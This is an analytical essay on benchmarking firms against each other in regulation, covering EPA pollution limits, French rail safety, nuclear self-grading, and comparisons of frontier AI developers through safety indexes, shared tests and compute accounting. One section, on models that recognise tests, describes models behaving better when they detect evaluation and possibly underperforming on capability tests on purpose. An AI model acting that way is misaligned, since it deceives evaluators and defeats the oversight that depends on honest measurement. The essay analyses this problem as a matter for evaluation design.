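Regulators therefore often compare events that are more common than accidents. They can compare near misses, for example. *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022), by STRMTG, the French government's technical service for ski lifts and guided transport, defines a near miss as an event that could have killed or injured someone in other circumstances. If near misses are twenty times as common as accidents, a record of two accidents against five becomes 40 near misses against 100, and chance would almost never produce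 that difference.

Accidents are hard to hide, but the regulator usually learns of a near miss only if the firm notices and reports it. Suppose two firms each had 100 near misses, and one reported 40 of them while the other reported all 100. The firm with the better reporting would look more dangerous. A penalty for each reported near miss would encourage firms to stop looking for them. The regulator can reduce this problem by protecting firms that report and by checking their reports against equipment logs.

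Process measures record what a firm does to prevent accidents, such as how many safety inspections it completes on time. They provide data every month, even from one firm. However, they show only whether the firm took a precaution, not whether the precaution works. The regulator can test that only against accidents, which are too rare to provide a quick answer. Firms may also complete the inspections that the regulator counts and neglect others.

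An audit can cover things that counts miss, such as whether night-shift staff would dare to stop a machine. But two audit teams may judge the same plant differently, so differences between firms' scores may partly reflect who audited them. Firms can also prepare for a visit. Sending the same team to every firm, sometimes unannounced, helps with both problems.

### The best five polluters in America

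Since Congress amended it in 1990, the US Clean Air Act has required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set limits on toxic air pollutants by comparing polluters. The Act covers 189 pollutants, including mercury and chlorine, and the EPA must set limits for each category of large polluter. In a category with thirty or more existing sources, a limit must be at least as strict as the average achieved by the best-performing 12 percent. In smaller categories, the comparison is with the average of the "best performing 5 sources", according to the Act as quoted by the D.C. Circuit (2024), the federal appeals court that reviews these rules. A new plant must match the best similar source.

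Lawyers call this minimum the "MACT floor", after "maximum achievable control technology". The D.C. Circuit (2018) pointed out that the name is confusing, because the limits are caps on emissions. The minimum is also relative, since it depends on what other plants emit. EPA may not consider cost in setting the minimum, only in deciding whether to go beyond it, as the D.C. Circuit (2008) explained.

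The rule for small categories becomes less demanding as the number of plants falls. The best five plants are 17 percent of a category of 29, but 63 percent of a category of eight. If five or fewer are left, the average includes every plant, even the worst.

EPA also has to estimate what the best plants achieve from a few short tests. *Approach for Applying the Upper Prediction Limit to Limited Datasets*, a memo by Parker and Shrager (2014) of EPA, explains how the agency allows for this. When emissions are normally distributed, the limit is

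x̄ + t × √(s² × (1/n + 1/m))

Here x̄ is the average of n test runs, s² is their variance, and m is the number of runs, usually three, that inspectors will later average to check compliance. The multiplier t, from Student's t distribution, is larger when n is smaller. EPA usually chooses it so that a plant performing like the best ones has a 99 percent chance of passing. The table assumes that emissions average 100 with a standard deviation of 20.

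| Test runs | Multiplier t | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31.82 | 681 |
| 3 | 6.96 | 214 |
| 6 | 3.36 | 148 |
| 9 | 2.90 | 139 |

EPA does not use the formula with fewer than three test runs. It calls three to six runs a "limited dataset" and checks the result separately, sometimes lowering the confidence level to 95 or 90 percent if the limit looks too lenient. Plants picked for low test results may owe those results partly to luck, which would make the limit too strict. The formula's allowance for uncertainty makes the limit more lenient, but nothing ensures the two errors cancel out. Polluters also benefit from having less data, since with the same average and variance, a limit based on three runs allows 45 percent more pollution than one based on six.

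Parker and Shrager apply the method to furnaces that make manganese alloys. One category had only two furnaces, so both counted as the best. The proposed limit for one group of pollutants was 1,400 micrograms per cubic metre, about twice the two furnaces' average emissions. In such a category, the comparison requires hardly any improvement, although it stops the plants from becoming much dirtier.

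### What the courts allow

The D.C. Circuit has repeatedly corrected EPA's choice of benchmark. According to FindLaw's text of a 2007 ruling, EPA once based its limit for existing plants on the worst-performing plant that had the technology the best plants typically used. Suppose three of the best plants have filters and emit 10, 12 and 14 units, but a badly run plant with the same filter emits 50. EPA's method would allow every plant to emit 50. In 2001 the court held that the minimum standard has to reflect what the best plants actually achieve, even if other plants with the same equipment can't match it.

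FindLaw's *Sierra Club v. Environmental Protection Agency*, a 2018 ruling on brick and ceramic kilns, covers how EPA's formula handles small samples. In 2013 the court had found that EPA did not adequately explain how the formula could predict the best plants' emissions. It accepted a fuller explanation in 2016, and in 2018 it accepted the formula for as few as three runs. But it sent back five limits that EPA had adjusted by hand. For two of them, EPA had rejected data from the best kiln and used the second best without explaining how the law allowed this. EPA made a similar choice in the manganese memo. The furnace with the lowest average had such variable emissions that the formula gave a limit of 133, so EPA used a steadier furnace, which gave 72. That choice made the limit stricter and seems sensible, but officials who may choose the "best" firm after seeing the results can also choose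 which limit results.

In the 2018 ruling, the court also refused to let kilns choose among limits per tonne of bricks, per hour and by concentration, because each kiln could then pick the measure that suited it. It let EPA count plants that had cut their emissions enough to avoid being classed as large polluters, which kept the cleanest plants in the sample. It rejected the brickmakers' argument that some kilns have to use clay that contains more mercury. Courts reviewing cost benchmarks have been much more willing to accept differences between firms as an excuse. A stricter approach makes more sense for poisons, since mercury from unusual clay is just as harmful, but some plants may be unable to comply at a reasonable cost.

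The ruling also shows how a good result can count against a firm. Kohler, which makes toilets and sinks, built a kiln in 2005 with a scrubber, a device that cleans exhaust gases, and shut the scrubber down in 2009. EPA asked the company to turn it back on for a test, then used the result as one of the best five. The court agreed that Kohler had "achieved" those emissions, even though the kiln no longer ran with the scrubber on. The decision stops firms from lowering the standard by switching equipment off, but it gives them a reason not to try expensive equipment.

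### Eight steel mills

The best-five rule was harder to apply in steelmaking, where the United States has eight large mills of the relevant kind, owned by two companies. Judge Rao (2026), in *Clean Air Council v. Environmental Protection Agency*, describes problems with EPA's 2024 limits. One limit allowed smoke to block no more than 8 percent of the light when an operator deliberately opened a valve to release pressure from a blast furnace. EPA had measured only openings planned at least two hours ahead, which leave time to reduce the smoke, but applied the limit to all deliberate openings. Its data on the best mills were also incomplete, and further data from one of them showed thicker smoke.

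Another limit capped unplanned openings at the highest number observed in the best five mills. EPA set the cap without counting openings of valves connected to pollution-control equipment, but the mills had to count them. The limit for slag, the waste from the furnaces, was based on measurements that were too low. In 2025 EPA moved the one- and two-year deadlines for these rules to April 2027, and in July 2026 the court upheld the delay.

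The court ruled only on the deadlines. Challenges to the limits are on hold while EPA reviews them. Several of the mistakes involved measuring something other than what the rule restricted, which would be a mistake in an industry of any size. But correcting one mill's figures moves an average of five mills by a fifth of the correction, compared with a twelfth in a category of a hundred, where the average covers twelve. Much of the new information arrived only after EPA had issued the rule. Rao does not suggest that the companies withheld any of it, but a company has little reason to volunteer data early when late data lead to a delay.

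A company can also search its records for the test that best supports its case. SunCoke, which makes coke for blast furnaces, objected in a court filing reproduced by ToxicDocs (2024) that one of its facilities had emitted 159 percent of a new limit in a 2006 test. EPA had mostly used tests from the five years before 2016. One old result may show that emissions vary more than EPA assumed, or only that the facility performed unusually badly that day. To prevent such disputes, the regulator can fix the testing period in advance and require every plant to submit all its results from that period.

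### At least as good as the trains already running

France uses a principle called GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, or "globally at least as good"), which needs only one comparator. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes it as requiring a new system to exceed the safety and performance of existing ones, but the French phrase means only that the new system must be no worse. The term in French law is now GAME, with *équivalent* in place of *aussi bon*. CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2017), the European rail standard, includes the principle in an advisory annex with two other ways of deciding how much risk to accept, but a 2017 French decree makes it binding for metros, trams and similar systems.

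Under the decree, a new or modified system must be at least as safe overall as the existing system or a comparable one, given current good practice and experience. According to STRMTG, any applicable technical regulation comes first. Beyond that, a builder can show that the system is safe enough by following recognised standards, comparing the design with a system already in use, or analysing the risks directly. A builder who uses comparison must list every difference from the reference system and deal with those that affect safety. The reference system must have run for at least two years without an accident or near miss that revealed a safety defect.

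Two years without a serious accident are weak evidence that a line is safe. By the same reasoning as before, they rule out only rates above about 1.5 serious accidents a year. A line that averaged one a year would still have a 14 percent chance of passing the test. Counting near misses makes the test stricter, but most of the assurance has to come from the standards and the engineering analysis.

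STRMTG's guide also restricts what "overall" can mean. A builder may make up for a weak component with a stronger one or with more maintenance, but may not offset a higher risk of derailment with fewer injuries to individual pedestrians. The builder also may not take credit for people who switch from cars to the safer new tram, because almost any tram would then pass and safety would decline. Matching a system that has proved unsafe is not enough either, which amounts to an absolute minimum, although the guide gives no number for it.

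The principle is less useful when a technology is new. For driverless shuttles and lorries, STRMTG's *Principe « GAME » Globalement Au Moins Équivalent* (2025) allows a separate safety study where no comparable system exists. Another approach, "positive risk balance", compares an automated vehicle with a modern car driven by a person. That benchmark is outside the industry, so the companies can't lower the standard by all performing badly.

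*Fiche de position stratégique GT 3* (2025), from France's rail safety authority, EPSF, reports that the European Commission was also completing a common method for assessing rail operators' safety levels and performance, which would let regulators compare the operators themselves. A shared definition of an incident would let regulators pool records from many countries, which is important because rare accidents leave each country with too little data of its own.

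### The nuclear industry grades itself

US utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant. Its teams, which include staff from other utilities, visit each plant every few years and grade it from 1 (best) to 5. INPO shares the grades with the utilities' chief executives but does not publish them. The industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, requires its members to belong to INPO and considers the grades when setting premiums. A poor grade therefore raises a utility's premiums and lowers its standing among its peers.

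The grades combine an absolute standard with comparison. INPO judges plants against its own written objectives, so in principle every plant could fail, but the grades also let executives see which plants are behind. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), an INPO official says that between visits the institute also collects data on components, power output and events. With these data, a station can compare its reactors with one another, and a utility can compare its plants with the whole industry. When reviewers find a serious enough gap, they write up an "area for improvement".

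Competitors agree to this partly because an accident at one plant threatens them all. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, a presidential commission suggested a similar body for oil drilling. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* quotes its conclusion that an industry's reputation and perhaps its survival "ultimately turn on its lowest-performing members". This shared risk gives firms a reason to prevent harm to outsiders, but only to the extent that the harm also hurts the industry. Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* lists obstacles to copying the model: drilling methods vary more, cooperation between oil companies raises more antitrust concerns, and companies would worry about revealing trade secrets.

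It is hard to tell how much INPO has improved safety. Unplanned reactor shutdowns became much rarer in the decades after 1980, as one would expect if the grades worked. But the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and owners had a strong financial reason to avoid shutdowns. Every utility with a reactor joined INPO, so there were no non-members to compare them with. The accident record is not enough to tell either. American plants have run for more than 4,000 reactor-years since 1979 without another core meltdown, which shows only that the average reactor's risk is probably below about 1 in 1,300 a year.

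INPO also has the weaknesses of a club. In the blog post *Why is INPO far more effective than*, Devanney argues that the big utilities control it, that they don't welcome new competitors, and that it never weighs safety against cost. Leaving out cost is partly deliberate, since the government and the owners can consider it. Control by the big utilities matters more now that new companies are entering the industry. In *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, Camacho (2026) reports that several reactor startups are reluctant to join. They may object to rules written for much larger reactors, or simply want less scrutiny. If they stay out, members can at last be compared with non-members, but the startups' reactors will be so different that the comparison may reveal little about INPO. Keeping grades secret is meant to help managers speak more openly to reviewers, but it also prevents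 outsiders from checking whether the grades are too generous.

### When the whole industry is behind

A federal appeals court faced the problem of a low common standard in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs were towing barges of coal up the Atlantic coast in March 1928 when a gale sank two of the barges. Radio stations had broadcast storm warnings, but neither tug had a working receiver. Although most tug companies did not supply radios, Judge Learned Hand held the tugs liable because a receiver was cheap and reasonably reliable. He reasoned that firms' usual practice is often good evidence of what is prudent, but that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices.

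Under this negligence rule, a court compares a firm's conduct with what a careful firm would have done, not with what other firms did. A firm therefore can't escape liability just because the rest of its industry is equally careless, as it could under a relative standard. But the court decides only after someone has suffered harm, and it needs some way to judge the missing precaution. Radios were an easy case because they were already on sale and at least one other tug line had fitted them. It would have been much harder to show that a precaution was practical if nobody had tried it yet.

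This example compares a relative standard, an absolute floor and the two combined. Three firms begin with yearly accident risks of 4, 5 and 9 in 1,000, which better technology reduces years later to 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7 in 1,000. The relative standard requires each firm to match the average risk of the other two, and the absolute floor caps each firm's risk at 1 in 1,000.

| Rule | What it requires at first | What it requires later |
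|---|---|---|
| Relative standard | The worst firm must go from 9 to 4.5 | The worst firm must go from 0.7 to 0.25 |
| Absolute floor | Every firm must reach 1 | Nothing |
| Both, whichever is stricter | Every firm must reach 1 | The worst firm must go from 0.7 to 0.25 |

The combination is the best protection in theory, but an absolute floor requires a number the regulator can justify, which is often hard to find. In the brick case, EPA tried to limit acid gases by their effects on health instead of by comparison. According to FindLaw's text of the ruling, the court rejected this approach because the agency had little research on whether the gases cause cancer and could not show that its limits left the "ample margin of safety" the law requires. Congress had turned to comparison in 1990 largely because uncertainty about health risks had held up the earlier, health-based rules, whereas EPA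 can measure what the best plants emit long before anyone knows what level is harmless.

Requiring zero risk does not avoid the difficulty. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving Regulation* (2025) notes that parts of German law on driverless cars, taken literally, would forbid the cars, because some risk always remains. Wording that refers to the general risk of an accident relaxes this requirement and implies that the cars must be about as safe as human drivers.

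The Clean Air Act deals with the problem by using the two kinds of standard in turn. EPA first sets limits by comparison, and within eight years it must decide whether the remaining risk calls for stricter ones that protect public health with an ample margin of safety. It must also review the limits at least every eight years. The first limits give people some protection while the evidence on harm is incomplete, but the second step can come late. For the steel mills, EPA set the first limits in 2003 and didn't finish the reviews until 2020.

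With few firms, the regulator has to rely more on the floor. Three companies that all hold back can keep a relative standard low for years, and the regulator may never learn that they could have done better. A floor of 1 in 1,000 still applies if two of them merge and the third closes. But no accident record could prove that a single firm meets such a floor, so the regulator has to translate it into requirements it can inspect, such as a barrier, an equipment test, or a condition under which the plant must shut down.

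## Measuring frontier AI developers against one another

A regulator setting standards for AI developers by comparison would first count the comparable firms, as Ofwat or Ofgem would. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* names five developers as the best resourced: OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs within Google and Meta. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine, adding Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai from China and Mistral from France. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores thirteen, but some, such as IBM and the image company Midjourney, are not at the frontier.

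Even nine is a generous count of frontier developers. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, chose its nine partly from a public leaderboard of AI models in April 2026, but it also wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. It kept DeepSeek for one more edition although the company had no model in the top ten at the time.

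### How the developers differ

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute, or processing power, at the end of 2025. The five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. They also earn money differently. OpenAI and Anthropic mainly sell access to their models, while Google and Meta also build theirs into ad-funded services.

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral have done this for many models. Anyone can then run the model privately or retrain it to remove its safeguards, and the developer can neither monitor that use nor withdraw the model. A developer that keeps its weights private can monitor use and withdraw the model, but it has to pay for the monitoring. Higher spending on monitoring may therefore reflect how a company releases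 its models more than how careful it is.

A developer's country also affects the comparison. Chinese developers have to register their services and pass security assessments but make few voluntary safety commitments, whereas American developers have relied heavily on them. The Future of Life Institute therefore gave its reviewers a summary of Chinese rules. It noted that it isn't obvious whether companies are more likely to keep their own promises or to follow draft laws.

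These differences also overlap. All three Chinese developers in the index publish weights, and none is among Epoch AI's five best resourced. If they score badly, a regulator can't tell from the scores whether to attribute this to their country, their openness, their resources or a lack of care. The same problem arose with the water companies that served areas both hilly and sparsely populated. Nine firms are too few to estimate so many effects.

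Some of the developers also have financial ties. Google is an investor in Anthropic, for example, but this tie is probably too weak to make the two behave as one firm. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October to sell shares to the public, a company that its founders are setting up will hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters.

### What the AI Safety Index measures

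The index has 37 indicators, grouped into six domains, including whether a company tests its models for dangerous capabilities and whether it protects whistleblowers. The institute's staff collected evidence up to June 3, 2026, mostly from public documents. They also sent a 35-question survey to each of the nine companies, and five answered it.

Seven outside experts then graded the companies. Each expert graded only domains in their own field and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The grading scales describe absolute standards, so every company could fail. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain and then averaged the six domain grades, counting an A as 4.0 and an F as 0.

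| Developer | Country | Overall score | Grade for current harms | Published safety framework | Answered survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | 2.66 | B− | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | US | 2.28 | C | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | US | 2.01 | C | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | US | 1.32 | D− | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | C− | No | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | C− | No | No |
| xAI | US | 0.65 | F | Yes | No |
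| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | D− | No | No |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 | F | No | No |

Most of the index is based on documents, namely policies, published test results and safety frameworks, which set out which capabilities call for which safeguards. The institute acknowledges that it is hard to tell a company that does little from one that discloses little. Companies so rarely publish what they spend on protecting model weights from theft, for example, that the index can't assess it. The institute also can't verify companies' claims, so it has to assume that their official reports are true.

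Answering the survey is one of the indicators. The five companies that answered scored 1.83 on average, compared with 0.58 for the four that did not. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, but answering also lets a company describe good practices it has never published. xAI dropped from fourth place to seventh in the first edition for which it did not return the survey. The missing answers may explain part of the fall, but the reviewers also criticised the company over reports that people had used its Grok model to make sexual images of children.

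The "current harms" domain comes closest to measuring outcomes. It covers models' results on standard safety tests and companies' records of serious incidents. Z.ai and Alibaba scored better than Meta in this domain, though Meta is well ahead of both overall, so a regulator who cared mainly about outcomes would rank the companies differently. But the reviewers thought the standard tests check little more than "basic functionality", and an incident is more likely to reach the newspapers if the company has hundreds of millions of users.

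The weights also affect the result. Each domain counts for a sixth of the score, although information sharing has ten indicators and existential safety, which concerns preparation for extreme risks from future AI, has four. No company got more than a D+ for existential safety, so a regulator who gave that domain half of the total weight would lower the leaders' scores and bring all nine companies closer together.

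The institute keeps the experts' individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't calculate how much they disagreed. Suppose four experts graded each domain, and each grade had an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.5. The gap between two companies' overall scores would then have a standard error of about 0.14. OpenAI's lead of 0.27 over Google DeepMind would fall just short of statistical significance, and Z.ai's lead of 0.01 over Alibaba would be too small to distinguish from grading error. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because all the experts worked from the same evidence, and any mistake in it would have affected all their grades.

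Letter grades hide this uncertainty. The index's summary table gives OpenAI a C, but its discussion of the results gives the company a C+ for the same score of 2.28. On the index's scale, a C+ starts at 2.3. If a law required a C+, 0.02 points would decide whether the company complied.

### Nine scores and several possible benchmarks

The nine scores can illustrate how much a relative standard depends on which developers are compared. They are expert opinions, so the exercise shows how the arithmetic works and does not measure how safe any developer is. A developer that scores 2 is not necessarily twice as safe as one that scores 1.

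| Companies compared | Median | Upper quartile | Average of Google DeepMind's peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine | 0.88 | 2.01 | 1.18 |
| All except DeepSeek | 1.10 | 2.08 | 1.28 |
| The five American companies | 2.01 | 2.28 | 1.73 |
| The top three | 2.28 | 2.47 | 2.47 |

Narrowing the comparison from all nine companies to the top three raises the median score from 0.88, a D−, to 2.28, without any change in what the companies do. Google DeepMind scores 2.01, which is 0.83 above the average of the other eight companies but 0.46 below the average of the other two in the top three. Its managers would therefore have good reason to argue that companies outside the top three, such as Mistral, are frontier developers and belong in the comparison.

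Small decisions about which firms to include can also change the median. DeepSeek was in the index only because the institute kept it for another edition. Removing it raises the median by a quarter, from 0.88 to 1.10.

The upper quartile changes much less, from 2.01 to 2.47, because adding weak companies affects the bottom of the ranking more than the top. A regulator who could not decide which companies to compare would therefore do better with a target near the top. But one or two leading companies would determine that target. If Anthropic's score fell to 2.28, the upper quartile of the top three would fall from 2.47 to 2.28.

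### Scores for transparency

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and elsewhere compile, scores companies out of 100 on how much they publish about matters such as training data, risks and the effects of their models. In 2025 the average was 40. IBM scored 95, and according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, xAI and Midjourney scored 14, among the lowest in the index's history. The index measures only disclosure, not how safe a model is, so a company could earn points by describing a poor safety test in full.

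Scores also depend on who collected the information. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists seven companies that wrote their own reports, including OpenAI, Google and Meta. The index team wrote the other six reports, including those for Anthropic, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI. A company that writes its own report can add facts that a researcher might miss in public documents.

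Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that the four companies that sell to other businesses scored about five times as many points as the other nine on questions about how companies build their models. This fits poorly with Stanford HAI's conclusion that transparency depends mainly on each company's own priorities. Business customers probably ask more questions before they buy, which gives all four companies an incentive to disclose more. But with only four companies in the group, the difference could also come from one or two that are unusually open.

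The 2025 index also contains some evidence on how public ranking affects developers. Five large developers that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, all scored in the middle. The index team suggests that big companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but gain little from a high one. If so, publishing a ranking discourages companies from being the worst but gives the better ones little reason to improve.

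### Giving every model the same test

Giving different developers' models the same tests comes closer to measuring outcomes than reviewing documents does. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, runs its own tests on models from several developers, such as whether they can break into a simulated computer network. METR, a nonprofit, gives different developers' models the same tasks and estimates the length of task each model can complete with a 50% success rate. It measures a task's length by how long a skilled person would need to complete it.

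These tests mostly measure capability, and a more capable model isn't a safer one. A regulator can use the results more like a cost driver, to help show which developers' models are similar enough to compare and which need stronger safeguards.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tried a more direct comparison by running their own safety tests on each other's publicly available models. In OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy, Anthropic's models refused to answer up to 70 percent of the questions, while OpenAI's reasoning models refused less often but gave more wrong answers. Which company did better depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. The exchange also had only two participants, and each had its own tests while developing its models. A company has probably fixed the problems its own tests find, which gives it an advantage whenever those tests become the standard.

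Test conditions also have to match across developers. Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that it sets the limit on outside testers' queries case by case, and that it made very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro between the final safety tests and release. OpenAI said that outside testers had finished their safety tests only after its staff were already using the model widely. A tester with more queries or more time will usually find more faults, so the more thoroughly tested model may look worse.

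### Models that recognise a test

Developers and outside evaluators have both reported models remarking that they were probably being tested. This matters if a model behaves better when it recognises a test. Suppose two models would each do something harmful in 10 percent of certain situations in real use, but behave perfectly whenever they recognise a test.

| | Tests recognised | Harmful behavior in tests | Harmful behavior in real use |
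|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20% | 8% | 10% |
| Model B | 80% | 2% | 10% |

Model B looks four times as safe as model A, although they are equally dangerous. An evaluator who knew the recognition rates could divide 8 percent by 0.8 and 2 percent by 0.2 and get 10 percent for both. But a model can recognise a test without saying so, and nobody can yet measure the rate reliably. More capable models are probably better at recognising tests, so the error tends to favour the companies whose models could do the most harm.

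The problem is most serious for tests of how a model chooses to behave, such as whether it lies or exceeds its instructions, so comparisons of those results between developers are currently weak evidence. It is less serious for tests of whether an attacker can get a model to explain how to make a weapon, because the evaluator can check whether the answer would help. Capability tests are in between, since a model might deliberately do badly. Evaluators can reduce the problem by building tests from real tasks or, if the developer cooperates, by examining records of real use.

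### Evaluators inside a single developer

Outside evaluators learn more when a developer gives them internal access. From mid-August to late October 2026, METR studied internal data from Anthropic and interviewed its employees. According to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had been a year earlier. METR takes no payment for such work, but developers give it access to models and the credits to run them. Some other evaluators are less independent. The AI Safety Index notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind pay some of their outside testers.

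Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe in general terms what was missing.

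This arrangement makes it hard to compare developers. A second developer could not check whether METR had treated it in the same way, because it could not see what METR had seen at Anthropic. A Dutch tribunal rejected TenneT's efficiency score partly because TenneT could not make this kind of check. Secrecy is easier to justify for AI developers, because they compete with one another, unlike TenneT and its foreign counterparts, and because sharing the information might speed up the development that worries regulators. A regulator could address this problem by sending the same team to every developer and letting an independent expert see all the evidence on the developers' behalf.

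An earlier METR review shows why the same team would also need to use the same method. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that its Claude Opus 4.6 model posed very little risk of automating research because the model could not easily replace the company's entry-level researchers. The model had done so well on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests that they were no longer informative. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. Such a survey may be a sensible way for one company to check its own model, but nobody could compare the answers with those from another company, whose staff have different jobs and different ideas of what an entry-level researcher does.

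### What a safety-cost benchmark would measure

A water company that supplies the same service for less money is more efficient. An AI developer that spends little on safety could be either efficient or negligent, and a regulator can't tell which from a cost benchmark without some measure of the safety the money bought. So the regulator could not calculate an efficiency ratio for safety and reward the developers with the lowest ratios.

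Cost figures would still help test a claim that a precaution is unaffordable. In August 2026 OpenAI paused some of its frontier training and introduced new safety monitoring. *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports the company's estimate of the overhead. If a job uses 100 units of compute, the monitoring uses roughly another 20, or about 17 percent of the total. A rival of similar size would find it hard to argue that such monitoring is impossible. The judge in the case of the tugs without radios reasoned the same way from a single comparator.

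The costs of safety fall into at least four groups:

- **Staff.** A headcount is simple to collect, but companies put different people in their safety teams. When the Future of Life Institute asked about technical safety staff, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named their teams without saying how many people were in them. Z.ai gave a number, "10+", for a team that works on the immediate safety of its products. Researchers who study risks from future models do a different job.
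- **Compute.** Companies already record what their chips are doing, and outsiders can check some of it against purchases and electricity use. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes Anthropic's view that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research.
- **Testing.** A regulator could count outside evaluators' working days and the queries they ran. Internal testing is harder to separate, because engineers use many of the same tests to see whether a model is good enough to sell.
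- **Delay.** This may be the largest cost and is the hardest to measure. If two companies each hold a model back for 30 days to test it, and one of them was waiting for new chips anyway, the delay costs that company almost nothing. Nobody outside can see when a company would otherwise have released its model.

Two developers with identical safety budgets can also give up quite different things, depending on where they get the compute. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. Taking the extra compute for safety from customers gives them less service but keeps new capabilities on schedule, while taking it from capability research delays new capabilities.

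In Gan's baseline simulation, extra safety work at customers' expense lowers the probability of a catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the initial risk is smaller. These results depend on an assumed figure for how much each unit of compute improves safety. Nobody has measured that figure, and a regulator would need it to judge whether a developer spends its safety budget well.

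### What developers disclose about their spending

In September 2026 Anthropic proposed that developers publish how they use their compute, and released figures of its own. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, the company estimated that safety work took about 6 percent of its compute for AI research and development between July 13 and 20. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also announced plans to have evaluators from several outside organisations check such figures, with about as much access as the company's own risk assessment teams have.

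Safety work's share of research can fall in a given week even if it is not cut. If safety work uses a steady 6 units while other research rises from 94 to 194 because a large training run has begun, the share drops from 6 to 3 percent. An average over a year, or over the whole development of a model, would be much more useful.

OpenAI's 20 percent and Anthropic's 6 percent also can't be used to compare the two companies' spending on safety. OpenAI's figure is the extra compute needed for one kind of safeguard, while Anthropic's is safety's share of all research and development.

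Securities filings have an advantage as a source because companies face penalties for misleading investors. More developers are now making these filings. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic's S-1*, notes that SpaceX, which owns xAI, listed on the stock market in June, that Anthropic filed in October, and that investors expect OpenAI to list in 2027. But American rules require a company to report its total spending on research and development and don't require it to report safety spending separately. The labs at Google and Meta are also parts of much larger companies, whose accounts combine AI with everything else.

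Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing has little on the risks to everyone else. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion and thinks Anthropic plays down how much it would sacrifice for safety. That would not be surprising in a document meant to sell shares. The same company might stress how expensive safety is when it asks a regulator for a lighter rule, so a regulator should be wary of figures that a company prepared for another audience.

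OpenAI's accounts for 2025 became public through the press. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, an investment newsletter, puts OpenAI's revenue at $13.07 billion and its costs at $34 billion. Close to half of those costs went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of compute. Prices between companies with such close ties may differ from market prices, and Google's lab uses chips and data centres that Google owns. If one developer pays $3 an hour for a chip and another records an internal cost of $2, the same safety test looks 50 percent more expensive at the first. Comparing hours of compute avoids this problem if someone converts the hours on different kinds of chips into a common unit.

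### Accounts that a regulator can compare

Utilities record their costs in prescribed categories, whereas AI developers have no common categories for safety costs. American electricity companies, for example, keep their books under a federal system of numbered accounts, in which the cost of trimming trees near overhead lines belongs in account 593. Even with such rules, companies can allocate costs differently, as Ofgem found in Britain.

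Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a standard account for compute, as a way of verifying a slowdown in AI development. Each developer would record what every job on its chips was for, who ran it and how long it took. It would then sort the jobs into a few categories, convert the chips into a common unit, and publish the shares, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would check the results. The developer would also describe a random sample of, say, 30 projects that it had classified as having nothing to do with capabilities. Their example of a disclosure looks like this:

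| Use of compute | Share |
|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Serving customers, with the results also used for training | 2% |
| Safeguards that check for misuse | 4% |
| Research and development that advances capabilities | 64% |
| Other research and development | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

If all of the "other" research is safety research, a company with these accounts could truthfully say that safety takes 4 percent of all its compute, 6 percent of its compute for research and development, or, with safeguards against misuse included, 8 percent of all its compute. Until developers agree on what to count and what to divide it by, a difference of this size between two of them does not show that either devotes a larger share of its compute to safety.

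### Work that serves both safety and capability

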